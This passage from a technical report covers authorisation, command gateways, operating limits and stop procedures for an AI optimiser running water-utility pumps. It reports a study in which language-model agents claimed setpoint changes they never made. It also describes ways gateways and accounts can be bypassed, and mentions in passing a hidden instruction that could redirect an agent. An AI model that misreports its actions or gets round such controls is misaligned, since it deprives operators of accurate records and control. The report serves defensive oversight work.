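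The delegation ends at 06:00. The server can shorten the lifetimes of the last command tokens so that they expire by the end of the shift, and the incoming operator, op-22, has to sign in and grant a new delegation. If op-22 is late, the optimiser can still calculate speeds but cannot send them, and the local controllers hold the pumps at their last setpoints. The outgoing operator, op-17, could grant another 15 minutes, but the extension should require a deliberate action, because an automatic one might authorise commands in op-17's name after op-17 has left.

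Commands the optimiser has already sent stay in force after the delegation expires. A speed it sent at 05:58 under op-17's delegation still applies at 06:30, when op-22 is in charge. The handover screen should list the setpoints the optimiser changed overnight, so that op-22 can accept or reverse them.

South reports that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions. This is a problem for a control room with two operators. If one runs the northern stations and the other the southern ones, the utility could issue a separate token for each half. But the optimiser balances all 30 stations together, so if the southern operator withdraws their delegation, the northern speeds may no longer be suitable.

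The chain may also be longer than in this example. A scheduling program between the optimiser and the gateway, for instance, could drop the record of who delegated what. Transaction tokens are a newer specification for this situation. NIST describes them as a way to pass authorisation along a chain of people and programs while narrowing it at each step.

### Approving one command, or asking two people

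For a specific approval, the token can be issued only after the operator has accepted the value. South recommends the Client Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol, which sends the request to a separate device, such as the operator's phone. The agent can do other work while it waits. It gets the answer by checking repeatedly, by receiving a notice that the answer is ready, or by receiving the answer itself.

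South presents CIBA as a way to secure meaningful human control. CIBA establishes who approved a request, but an operator can accept requests on a phone as carelessly as on a control-room screen. The phone may be worse, because it does not show the pressure at the neighbouring station.

Each request to approve a pump command includes a short message describing the action, which the gateway should write from the command itself. If the optimiser supplied the message, a fault could show the operator "raise to 82%" while the command contained 92%. The request should also expire before the next run. Otherwise, an operator who returns from a phone call at 02:17 could approve a speed calculated from the 02:09 readings, even though conditions may have changed.

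Two people approve any command that could do serious harm, such as closing a trunk main or making a large change to a chemical dose. Each approves the same command number and value from their own login, and the gateway waits for both approvals. The gateway has to link the two approvals itself because the "sub" field can identify only one person. It should also check that the logins belong to different people, since some staff have both an operator's and an administrator's account.

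Crews of two have proved as prone to automation bias as people working alone, so the second person should have a different task. The operator could check the trend on the screen while a technician reads the gauge at the station. This takes minutes and may mean waking somebody, so it suits planned operations but not a burst main. The Coalition for Secure AI makes a similar distinction in its example of an agent that pays invoices, which may make small payments to approved suppliers by itself but needs further approval for larger ones.

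### Old protocols and the command gateway

None of these fields fits into a Modbus message, so the gateway has to check the token, store it and then send an ordinary command. South describes gateways that do this for older business systems, exchanging a detailed token for the simple key or password they expect.

At the water utility, the gateway would take over the svc-opt login on the SCADA server. The utility would change the password, store it only in the gateway and configure the server to refuse svc-opt logins from any other address. If it skipped the last step, anyone who obtained the password could bypass every check.

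Several industrial standards can carry more than Modbus does:

| Standard | Identity of the device or program | Identity of the person | What the gateway still has to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modbus | A device address at most | None | Everything about who acted |
| OPC UA | A certificate for each client program | A user for each session, by password, certificate or token | Which delegation covers each command |
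| DNP3, basic version | Numeric device addresses | None | Everything about who acted |
| DNP3 with Secure Authentication (2012 version) | Numeric device addresses | A user number with its own key | Which person or program each number stands for |
| IEC 62351 | Certificates for both ends of a connection | An access token with a name and a role, such as operator or engineer | Which person delegated, if the name is the software's |

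OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial systems, comes closest to what the utility needs. It distinguishes the program from the user, and every request has a text field where the client can refer to its own audit log. The gateway could put the number 0210-14 there, and the receiving server could include it in its record of the change. But a server that accepts a token for the user may not understand the "act" field, so the gateway should still keep its own copy.

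The DNP3 protocol is widely used in electricity and water networks. Its Secure Authentication feature can make a device require authentication tied to a user number before it carries out a critical command. But if the SCADA server sends every command under the same user number, the device can confirm only that a command came from the server.

IEC 62351 is a family of security standards for power-system protocols, so it matters more to the transmission company with the voltage optimiser than to the water utility. Its part on access control assigns permissions to roles. A device could verify that svc-volt has the operator role without identifying which operator was on shift.

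The Coalition for Secure AI insists that systems check authority at every step, including the last one, but a Modbus controller cannot check authority. The utility could get closer by putting a small gateway in the cabinet at each of its 30 stations, but it would then have to maintain them all, and a technician could still bypass a gateway by connecting a laptop directly to the controller.

### NIST's project and the evidence so far

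NIST is trying to turn these standards into working examples. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, proposes a project at the agency's cybersecurity centre. Its open questions include how to tie an agent's identity to a person's when a human must approve an action, and how to trace an agent's actions back to human authorisation in a way nobody can later deny. The standards under consideration include OAuth, SPIFFE and SCIM. NIST plans to produce a practice guide based on systems it builds in its laboratories from commercial products.

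The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the summary of a talk scheduled for 10 November. NIST has since begun a series of posts. In the August post, on weak identity practices, NIST promised a sequel on the principles of durable agent design, which it published on 27 October as *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

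The project may be of limited help to a water utility. The three possible uses in the concept paper are office work, security analysis and software development, and none involves a control system. The utility's problem is easier in that its optimiser only ever needs to write to 30 known points, whereas Booth and colleagues ask how to restrict an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict. But it is also harder because most pump controllers, unlike most office software, cannot read a token.

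Other sources confirm that the technology is unfinished. The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST in March that people and agents expect detailed results from identity infrastructure that is "still maturing in its use and deployment". PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that, according to the official Doug Cossa, the US government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents.

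The evidence for these designs is mostly reasoning and worked examples. Neither Booth and colleagues nor the Coalition for Secure AI reports any trials. South considers OAuth effective and well understood for an agent that uses several tools inside one organisation, which is close to the utility's case. But South illustrates the harder problems with six scenarios, one of which concerns agents that control physical equipment.

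Oswal and Cadeddu have built a system in which each agent proves its identity, asks permission before every action and leaves a signed record that outsiders can verify. The system runs in a small number of private pilots, and they say they have no measured outcomes to report. They report that an agent under these controls needs several times as much code as an equivalent one without them, though later agents can reuse most of it.

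They also describe a component that was supposed to verify records but verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready. Any utility should plan for the same fault in a command gateway, which could forward every command while its status light stays green. To detect this, the utility could send the gateway an expired token every day and raise an alarm if the gateway accepts it.

No result in these documents shows how much faster or more accurately investigators find the responsible person when they have delegation records. A utility could measure this fairly cheaply by staging 20 commands on a test system, some from the model and others from a script, a remote session or a stolen credential. An engineer who did not know the source of each command would then try to identify what caused it and who authorised it, first from the ordinary logs and then from the gateway's.

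### Authority, paper owners and long chains

Several readers of NIST's August post objected that identifying an agent does not give it authority for a particular act. One, David Forbes of BLOCK VECTOR Technologies, argued that a system should refuse to act unless it can establish authority for the specific action. Oswal and Cadeddu agree that a proven identity without a policy is only "a label". The token for 02:10 partly addresses this objection, because it covers one value at one station for one minute. But it cannot show that 82% was a sensible speed, since the server would have issued a valid token for each of the 12 increases that followed the stuck gauge.

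The Foundation for American Innovation's *Human-Anchored Intent-Bound Delegation for AI Agents*, a response to NIST's concept paper, proposes tying each delegation to a purpose as well as a person. This could help with an AI agent that reads text, since a hidden instruction to open a valve would not fit the purpose "summarise tonight's alarms". It would help less with the optimiser, because incorrect gauge readings made every increase at station 14 appear to fit the purpose of maintaining pressure. Limits on values and plant conditions are the better remedy there.

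An account can also have an owner who knows little about it. An engineer who owns 60 service accounts and approves them all in one afternoon each year cannot explain many of them. The utility can expose this by making ownership lapse unless the owner renews it every quarter and answers a question that requires checking the account. The owner of svc-opt, for example, might have to state how many points it can write to, and checking would show 1,200 instead of 30. Capping the number of accounts per owner would also help, although it would take more engineers' time.

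Longer delegation chains can leave earlier actors unchecked. Suppose a planner asks an office assistant for cheaper pumping next week, the assistant passes the task to a scheduling agent, and that agent instructs the optimiser. Token exchange can record this chain by nesting one "act" field inside another. But under the standard, the receiving system bases its access decision on the subject and the current actor, and treats the earlier actors as information only. An error by the assistant would therefore be recorded but would not trigger a check.

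The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that permissions narrow at every step, that organisations set a maximum delegation depth, and that cancelling one delegation cancel all those below it. Cancellation is the difficult part, because some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, let an agent create a narrower token for another agent without contacting the original server. South calls revocation largely unsolved in such systems, because no central record shows which tokens are in circulation. Checking with a central server each time is slower, but the utility can tolerate the delay because the optimiser has five minutes between runs. The utility can also configure the gateway to refuse any token with more than one actor until there is a good reason to allow two.

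### Emergency access

The most serious practical worry is that a failed identity service could block an urgent command. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge this danger in their own system, which refuses every action when it cannot check permission, so an outage stops every agent that depends on it. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and some of that downtime may coincide with a power cut that also disturbs the pumps.

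Treating software and people differently is much of the answer. The Coalition for Secure AI requires gateways for highly capable agents to refuse commands if the gateways fail, and to have a safe fallback, such as returning control to people or halting the agent. If the authorisation server fails at 02:10, the optimiser loses write access, the pumps hold their speeds and an alarm prompts the operator to take over. In nine hours without the optimiser, the utility would miss about 105 runs and use some extra electricity. Holding the old speeds is not always safe, though, so engineers need to decide in advance which stations should switch to a simple local rule instead.

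The operator's own commands should not depend on the same server. Neither should protection relays or automatic generation control. For the operator, the utility can provide emergency access, often called break-glass access after the panel over a fire alarm. It might work like this:

- Each operator has a personal emergency credential, such as a hardware key in a sealed envelope, which the SCADA server can check without any network connection.
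- Using it sets off an alarm in the control room and alerts the duty manager.
- The access covers the valves and pumps that an operator might need in an emergency, and it ends after an hour unless the operator renews it.
- The SCADA server logs every command locally and copies the log to the central system when the connection returns.
- On the next working day, the operator and a manager go through the commands, record the reason for each and seal a new envelope.

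A single emergency password would be simpler than personal credentials, but it would bring back the shared account. The svc-opt account should never have emergency credentials, because they would give a program a permanent way around the gateway.

The review has to look at patterns as well as single events. The arrangement is working if operators break the seal twice a year during real outages. If they do it 20 times a month, the ordinary route is probably too slow, and punishing them would only teach them to avoid recording it. The utility should also rehearse, for example by switching off the authorisation server at a quiet time and timing how long an operator takes to close a valve with the emergency key. A burst main would lose a good deal of water while an operator spent six minutes looking for the envelope.

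## Tying commands to conditions and stopping them

Emergency access helps when the gateway blocks a command that an operator needs. On most nights, though, the optimiser sends commands too often for anyone to approve each one. An engineer can instead authorise the conditions in advance by signing an operating envelope. The command gateway then forwards every command within the envelope, and the operator sees only the rest.

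The gateway should enforce the envelope. The limits of 9 March were settings in the optimiser, so a contractor's script that logged in as svc-opt could have bypassed them. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which concerns shared research laboratories, recommends treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". It favours a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system, because neither a change to the agent's code nor a script with its own connection can then bypass the restriction.

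According to *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026), software should enforce a rule at run time only if it can observe the event beforehand, the rule gives a definite answer, the plant can tolerate the interruption, and reviewing the event afterwards would be too late. A limit of 1,300 revolutions per minute at station 14 meets all these criteria, so it suits a gateway. "Do not strain the old mains" gives no definite answer until an engineer works out which speeds and rates of change the mains can withstand.

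### Eight conditions for one command

Suppose the approval of 9 March had contained eight conditions and the gateway had enforced them. Let v be the proposed speed, v₀ the current setpoint and v₆₀ the setpoint an hour earlier. Let a be the age of the readings in seconds, and n the number of changes at the station in the past hour, including this one. The gateway passes a command only if every condition is true:

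(900 ≤ v ≤ 1,300) AND (|v − v₀| ≤ 25) AND (|v − v₆₀| ≤ 60) AND (no crew at the pump) AND (a ≤ 120) AND (time outside 06:00–09:00) AND (n ≤ 8) AND (date no later than 9 September)

The table shows how this rule applies to two commands for station 14. One is the 02:10 command, here dated 20 August. The other is from a night when the pressure gauge was stuck and the increases of 20 began at 04:00.

| Condition | Limit | 02:10 on 20 August | 04:15 on 26 August |
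|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 900 to 1,300 | 1,189 | 1,230 |
| Single change | At most 25 | 24 | 20 |
| Change over an hour | At most 60 | 39 | **80** |
| Plant state | No crew at the pump | No crew | No crew |
| Data freshness | At most 120 seconds old | 64 seconds | 64 seconds |
| Time window | Outside the morning peak | Outside | Outside |
| Command quota | At most 8 changes an hour | Third change | Fourth change |
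| Expiry | 9 September | 20 days left | 14 days left |
| Result | | Passed | Held |

With only the original limits, the stuck gauge would have come to an operator's attention at the eighth increase. With the hourly limit, this happens at the fourth. The freshness condition doesn't help, because the SCADA server polled the gauge a minute earlier and received a new copy of the same wrong number. The engineer could, for example, add a condition that holds further increases if three in a row have left the pressure reading unchanged.

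The quota covers a fault that the hourly limit misses. If the optimiser alternately adds and subtracts 20, the speed stays close to where it was an hour ago, but the motor and the pipes go through 12 changes an hour. Under the quota, the gateway would hold the ninth change.

The optimiser should not supply its own list of conditions. *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (D'Agati, Tricomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype gateway for factories in which each program declares what must be true for its command to run. When a program left out the condition that the production line was running, its restart command went through after every pause. Once the researchers made that condition mandatory for all restart commands, the gateway blocked every such case. The gateway also treats a missing value as a failed condition. Under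 that rule, a command at the water utility would wait if the record of crews at work were unavailable.

Some failed conditions should lead to refusal instead of a hold. An operator in the control room may reasonably release a speed change that is slightly too large, but should not be able to release any speed change while a crew has the pump open.

If the gateway holds 1% of the optimiser's 360 proposals an hour, the operator has far less to review than the three hours of work that approving every proposal would create:

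360 × 0.01 = 3.6 held commands; 3.6 × 30 seconds = 108 seconds an hour

The 1% is an assumption, and repeated proposals can quickly raise the actual figure. The optimiser will propose the increase at station 14 again at 04:20 and 04:25, and the operator's screen should show one item with a count instead of adding an item each time. Oswal and Cadeddu made a similar choice for their system's list of undefined actions, because an agent tends to keep retrying after a refusal, and a list with one row per attempt could grow without limit.

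A held command also goes out of date while it waits. D'Agati and colleagues analysed the event log of one job shop and found that fewer than 1% of decisions became invalid within a minute, except when the scheduler decided at the moment a machine fell idle. After an hour, between 5% and 43% had become invalid, depending on how the plant scheduled its work. The gateway should therefore run all eight checks again when the operator releases the command.

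### Who answers for the limits

The operator on shift never saw the 02:10 command and cannot explain why 1,189 was acceptable. Under advance authorisation, the people who set, tested and renewed the limits are responsible for explaining it. Each of them should sign for something specific enough to check.

| Task | Who signs | What the signature confirms | When to revisit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | The control engineer | The reason for each number, such as the age and pressure rating of the main | When a pipe, pump or gauge changes |
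| Testing them | An engineer who did not choose them | The gateway held a test command that broke each condition by itself, and passed one that met them all | When the gateway's software or the model changes |
| Renewing them | The owner of svc-opt | A review of held commands, near misses and changes to the network | Every six months, before the approval expires |
| Staffing | The operations manager | Operators have time to review held commands and may stop the optimiser | When shifts or the number of held commands change |

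The log should record the version of the rule used to approve each command. An investigator could then trace the 02:10 entry to the signed reasons for a limit of 25, even if the engineer has since changed the limit to 15. An operator who releases a held command is accountable for releasing it, because the gateway showed them which condition had failed.

The 02:10 command passed all eight checks even though the supplier had retrained the model six days earlier. The utility could add a ninth check, that the model matches its signed manifest. It would then need someone available to test each release, or the optimiser would go back to only giving advice. Without that check, the engineer would be accountable for commands from a model that nobody at the utility had examined.

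### Limits in live and simulated plants

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, tested runtime limits on a real air-handling plant of the type that serves industrial dry rooms. They let large language model agents change one setpoint per run. For each command, a fixed layer of code checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything. It then applied limits on step size, hourly change, cumulative change and the waiting time between changes. If a command passed, the layer wrote the value, read it back and logged it.

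In 14 runs, the agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25 of them. Of the refused commands, 15 were for a setpoint outside the run's permission, nine exceeded the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. The agents still brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs.

A refusal rate of 41% would be unworkable for the utility, because about 148 commands would be held every hour and reviewing them would take 74 minutes. But Joo and Kim deliberately did not tell the agents which setpoint they could use or what the limits were. An optimiser that engineers had configured with its own limits should break them far less often.

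Some of the layer's 25 refusals obstructed the agents' work, so they can't all be counted as prevented accidents. Eleven of the refused commands named the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's own instructions advise adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. In the temperature task, the agents had to warm the test chamber by 0.6 °C, but the cumulative limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. That was still enough to enter the target band, which began at 0.3 °C. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, describes this conflict between limits and tasks as a recurring trade-off and suggests limits that tighten under uncertainty. The utility could allow steps of 25 normally and 10 when neighbouring gauges disagree, provided that the engineer signs both figures.

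The check for recent changes by a person had no real test, because nobody touched the plant during the runs.

Joo and Kim also found that, in at least four runs, agents reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent described five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it sent no commands, and for four of them it gave readings that supposedly confirmed the new value. The record of what happened therefore has to be the gateway's log, not the agents' reports.

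D'Agati and colleagues studied the delay between checking a command and the command taking effect, a weakness the Korean tests did not examine. A gateway works from a copy of the plant's state, and the state can change before the command arrives. On a simulated production line, the researchers sent commands to restart the conveyor and had an operator pause the line up to 200 milliseconds later. In other trials, the operator paused the line and then resumed it before the command took effect.

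| Where the last check ran | Ran while the line was paused | Ran after a pause that had already ended |
|---|---|---|
| The gateway, using its copy of the line's state | 567 of 1,100 | 277 of 1,000 |
| The controller, checking that the line was running | 0 of 1,100 | 285 of 1,000 |
| The controller, comparing version numbers | 0 of 1,100 | 0 of 1,000 |

A version number is a counter that goes up whenever the line's state changes. The gateway sends the last number it read along with the command, and the controller rejects the command if the number has since changed. The zeros follow from this design, as the researchers acknowledge. They chose when to inject the pauses, so 567 of 1,100 does not estimate how often the problem would occur in a working factory. Their controllers were also software with no machinery attached.

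The water utility's gateway could be using much older information, because the SCADA server polls each station only once a minute. If a crew locked out the pump at 02:09:30, the gateway would still pass the 02:10 command. The pump's controller can prevent this by checking the lockout switch itself before changing the pump's speed. Even a controller that uses Modbus can do this, because the check doesn't depend on who sent the command.

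Checks can also be too sensitive. When unrelated data changed 100 times a second, a version number that covered everything made the gateway refuse 64% of valid commands. A version number that tracked only whether the command's own conditions were still true caused no such refusals, though it was slow to update once thousands of conditions were registered. Time limits can be too strict as well. If the engineer had set the freshness limit to 60 seconds, the gateway would have held both commands in the earlier table, because the readings, polled once a minute, were 64 seconds old.

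### Pushing data out and keeping interlocks separate

In their joint guidance, CISA and its partner agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no persistent connection back in. They recommend one-way transfers and staging areas with an audit record for data that must reach the business network. The utility's SCADA server could send its 90 readings to a copy of the archive outside the control network, where the optimiser would read them. An intruder who took over the optimiser could see old pressure readings but would have no open route to a pump.

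The agencies' advice on pushing data out suits an advisory system well, but an optimiser that also issues commands needs a way to send them into the control network, which the advice does not describe. The utility could have the optimiser leave a file of 30 proposed speeds at the boundary. A gateway inside the control network would collect the file every five minutes and reject anything in it except station numbers and speeds. The optimiser could never open a connection to the control network itself, and if the gateway stopped collecting the file, the optimiser would go back to being an advisory system.

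Pumps also need protection that works when the optimiser, the gateway and the account have all failed. At station 14 this might be a relief valve and a pressure switch that cuts power to the motor. The switch needs its own sensor and wiring, and svc-opt must not be able to alter its settings. The role that the contractor copied for svc-opt included alarm limits, so svc-opt could also have access to the switch's settings if the utility keeps interlock settings on the same server.

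Suppose the gateway lets through one dangerous command in 100, and the pressure switch fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both will fail together one time in 10,000. If the gateway and the switch rely on the same gauge, a single stuck gauge can make both fail, and they could fail together as often as one time in 100.

CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. D'Agati and colleagues similarly keep emergency stops on a path that bypasses their gateway. An envelope limits what the optimiser may request, but it cannot guarantee that the pipe won't fail.

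### Stopping the optimiser

At 02:12 the operator sees pressure climbing in the old mains and asks an administrator to disable svc-opt. Three things can carry on regardless:

- If the SCADA server checks the account only at login, a session that has been open since March stays open.
- Commands may be waiting in a queue, in a scheduled script or on the list of held items.
- The controllers keep every setpoint they have already accepted, so the pump at station 14 continues to run at 1,189.

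Oswal and Cadeddu deal with open sessions by checking a kill switch at every authorisation, so that it takes effect on the agent's next action rather than when its credential expires. They warn that operators will hesitate to use a slow kill switch.

In 330 trials, D'Agati and colleagues sent a stop to a machine while the gateway was still processing a restart command for it. The gateway sent the restart after the stop in 238 of those trials. They then had each stop record its time and made the gateway refuse any command decided before that time. With that rule, no restart followed a stop in 330 trials. The rule cannot recall a command that has already passed its last check, so operators still have to look at the equipment.

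At the utility, the steps to a known safe state could run in this order:

1. The operator presses a stop button at the gateway, which then refuses everything from the optimiser, including speeds it calculated before 02:12.
2. The gateway discards held commands. The administrator closes open sessions and cancels scheduled tasks.
3. The operator lists the setpoints that the optimiser has changed since the last state known to be good, such as the one at the 22:00 handover.
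4. The operator moves the stations to their fallback a few at a time. Some pumps can keep their current speed, some return to an earlier one, and some switch to a simple local rule that maintains pressure.
5. At the next polls, the operator confirms that speeds and pressures are as expected. A technician visits any station with a doubtful gauge.
6. The administrator disables svc-opt and its credentials, and saves the logs and the model before anyone restarts the optimiser's server.

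Disabling the account comes last because it doesn't change speeds already in force, and because the administrator may be asleep when the operator needs to act. If someone may have stolen the password, the administrator should disable the account at the same time as the first step.

The operator on shift, the control engineer and the duty manager should each be able to start this sequence without asking anyone. A crew at a station should be able to switch its pump to local control. The gateway can also start the sequence automatically. Joo and Kim ended a run after five refusals in a row, and after every run their software restored the original setpoint and read it back. Restarting should be harder; for instance, it could require both the owner of svc-opt and the operator on shift to agree. The supplier's staff may ask for a stop but should not be able to restart the optimiser.

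The utility must define for itself which commands count as stops. D'Agati and colleagues let stops skip every check that could delay them, so a restart command wrongly classed as a stop would skip them too.

CISA asks operators to set thresholds in advance for returning to a system without AI, either conventional automation or manual control. It also asks them to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their safety and incident response procedures. The utility might set one threshold at ten held commands in an hour and another at the loss of readings from three stations.

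A utility can rehearse a stop to find out whether it works. *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* (Tsipursky, 2026) proposes a drill in which a test agent carries out several harmless simulated changes and an employee withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, any tasks handed to other programs have ended, and the logs recorded it all. The article is an opinion column about broadband networks and reports no results, but the drill would transfer easily to a test copy of the SCADA server. The utility should also check which setpoints remain in force after everything else has stopped.

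### Combined commands, old limits and harmful fallbacks

Checks on single commands can miss harm that builds up across stations. Suppose six stations feed the same district and each raises its speed by 60 in an hour. Every command passes, but the district receives all six increases at once. A leak detector could make matters worse by closing a valve in the same district, although that command may also be within its limits. The gateway has to receive the commands of both programs and apply limits to the district, such as a maximum predicted pressure or a maximum of two increases per run, as well as to each pump.

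Engineers cannot test every combination of pump speeds, because even if each of the 30 stations runs only at its lowest or highest permitted speed, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, cases. They can simulate all 435 pairs of stations and the combinations that worry them most, such as every pump running at full speed at night, when customers use little water. The relief valves have to protect against any dangerous combinations that the simulations miss.

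Limits also go out of date. A main that could withstand a rise of 60 an hour in March may be weaker after a dry summer has shifted the soil. An expiry date forces a review, but an engineer can renew eight conditions without checking them, just as an operator can click "accept" without reading. The renewal form should therefore show how many commands each limit held, how many of those the operators released, and which pipes and pumps have changed. If operators released 49 of the 50 commands that one limit held, seeded errors could help show whether the limit is too tight or the operators have stopped reading the commands.

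Expiry can also overload the operator. If nobody renews the approval by 9 September, the gateway will hold every proposal from midnight, and the night operator will have 360 an hour to review. The utility should send warnings weeks ahead and set approvals to expire at 10 a.m. on a weekday. If an approval does lapse, the utility should return the optimiser to advisory mode so that held proposals don't fill the queue.

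A fallback can itself cause damage. Pumps that keep their 02:12 speeds will deliver too little water when demand rises in the morning, and low pressure can let dirty groundwater into leaking pipes. An operator who restores 30 earlier setpoints all at once can send a pressure surge through the mains that the stop was meant to protect. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who has not balanced the network by hand for a year may do worse than a mediocre optimiser.

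The fallback therefore needs the same treatment as the envelope, with limits on how quickly pumps may change over, a named engineer who signs for it, and tests at different times of day. Running one shift a month without the optimiser would use some extra electricity but keep the operators in practice.
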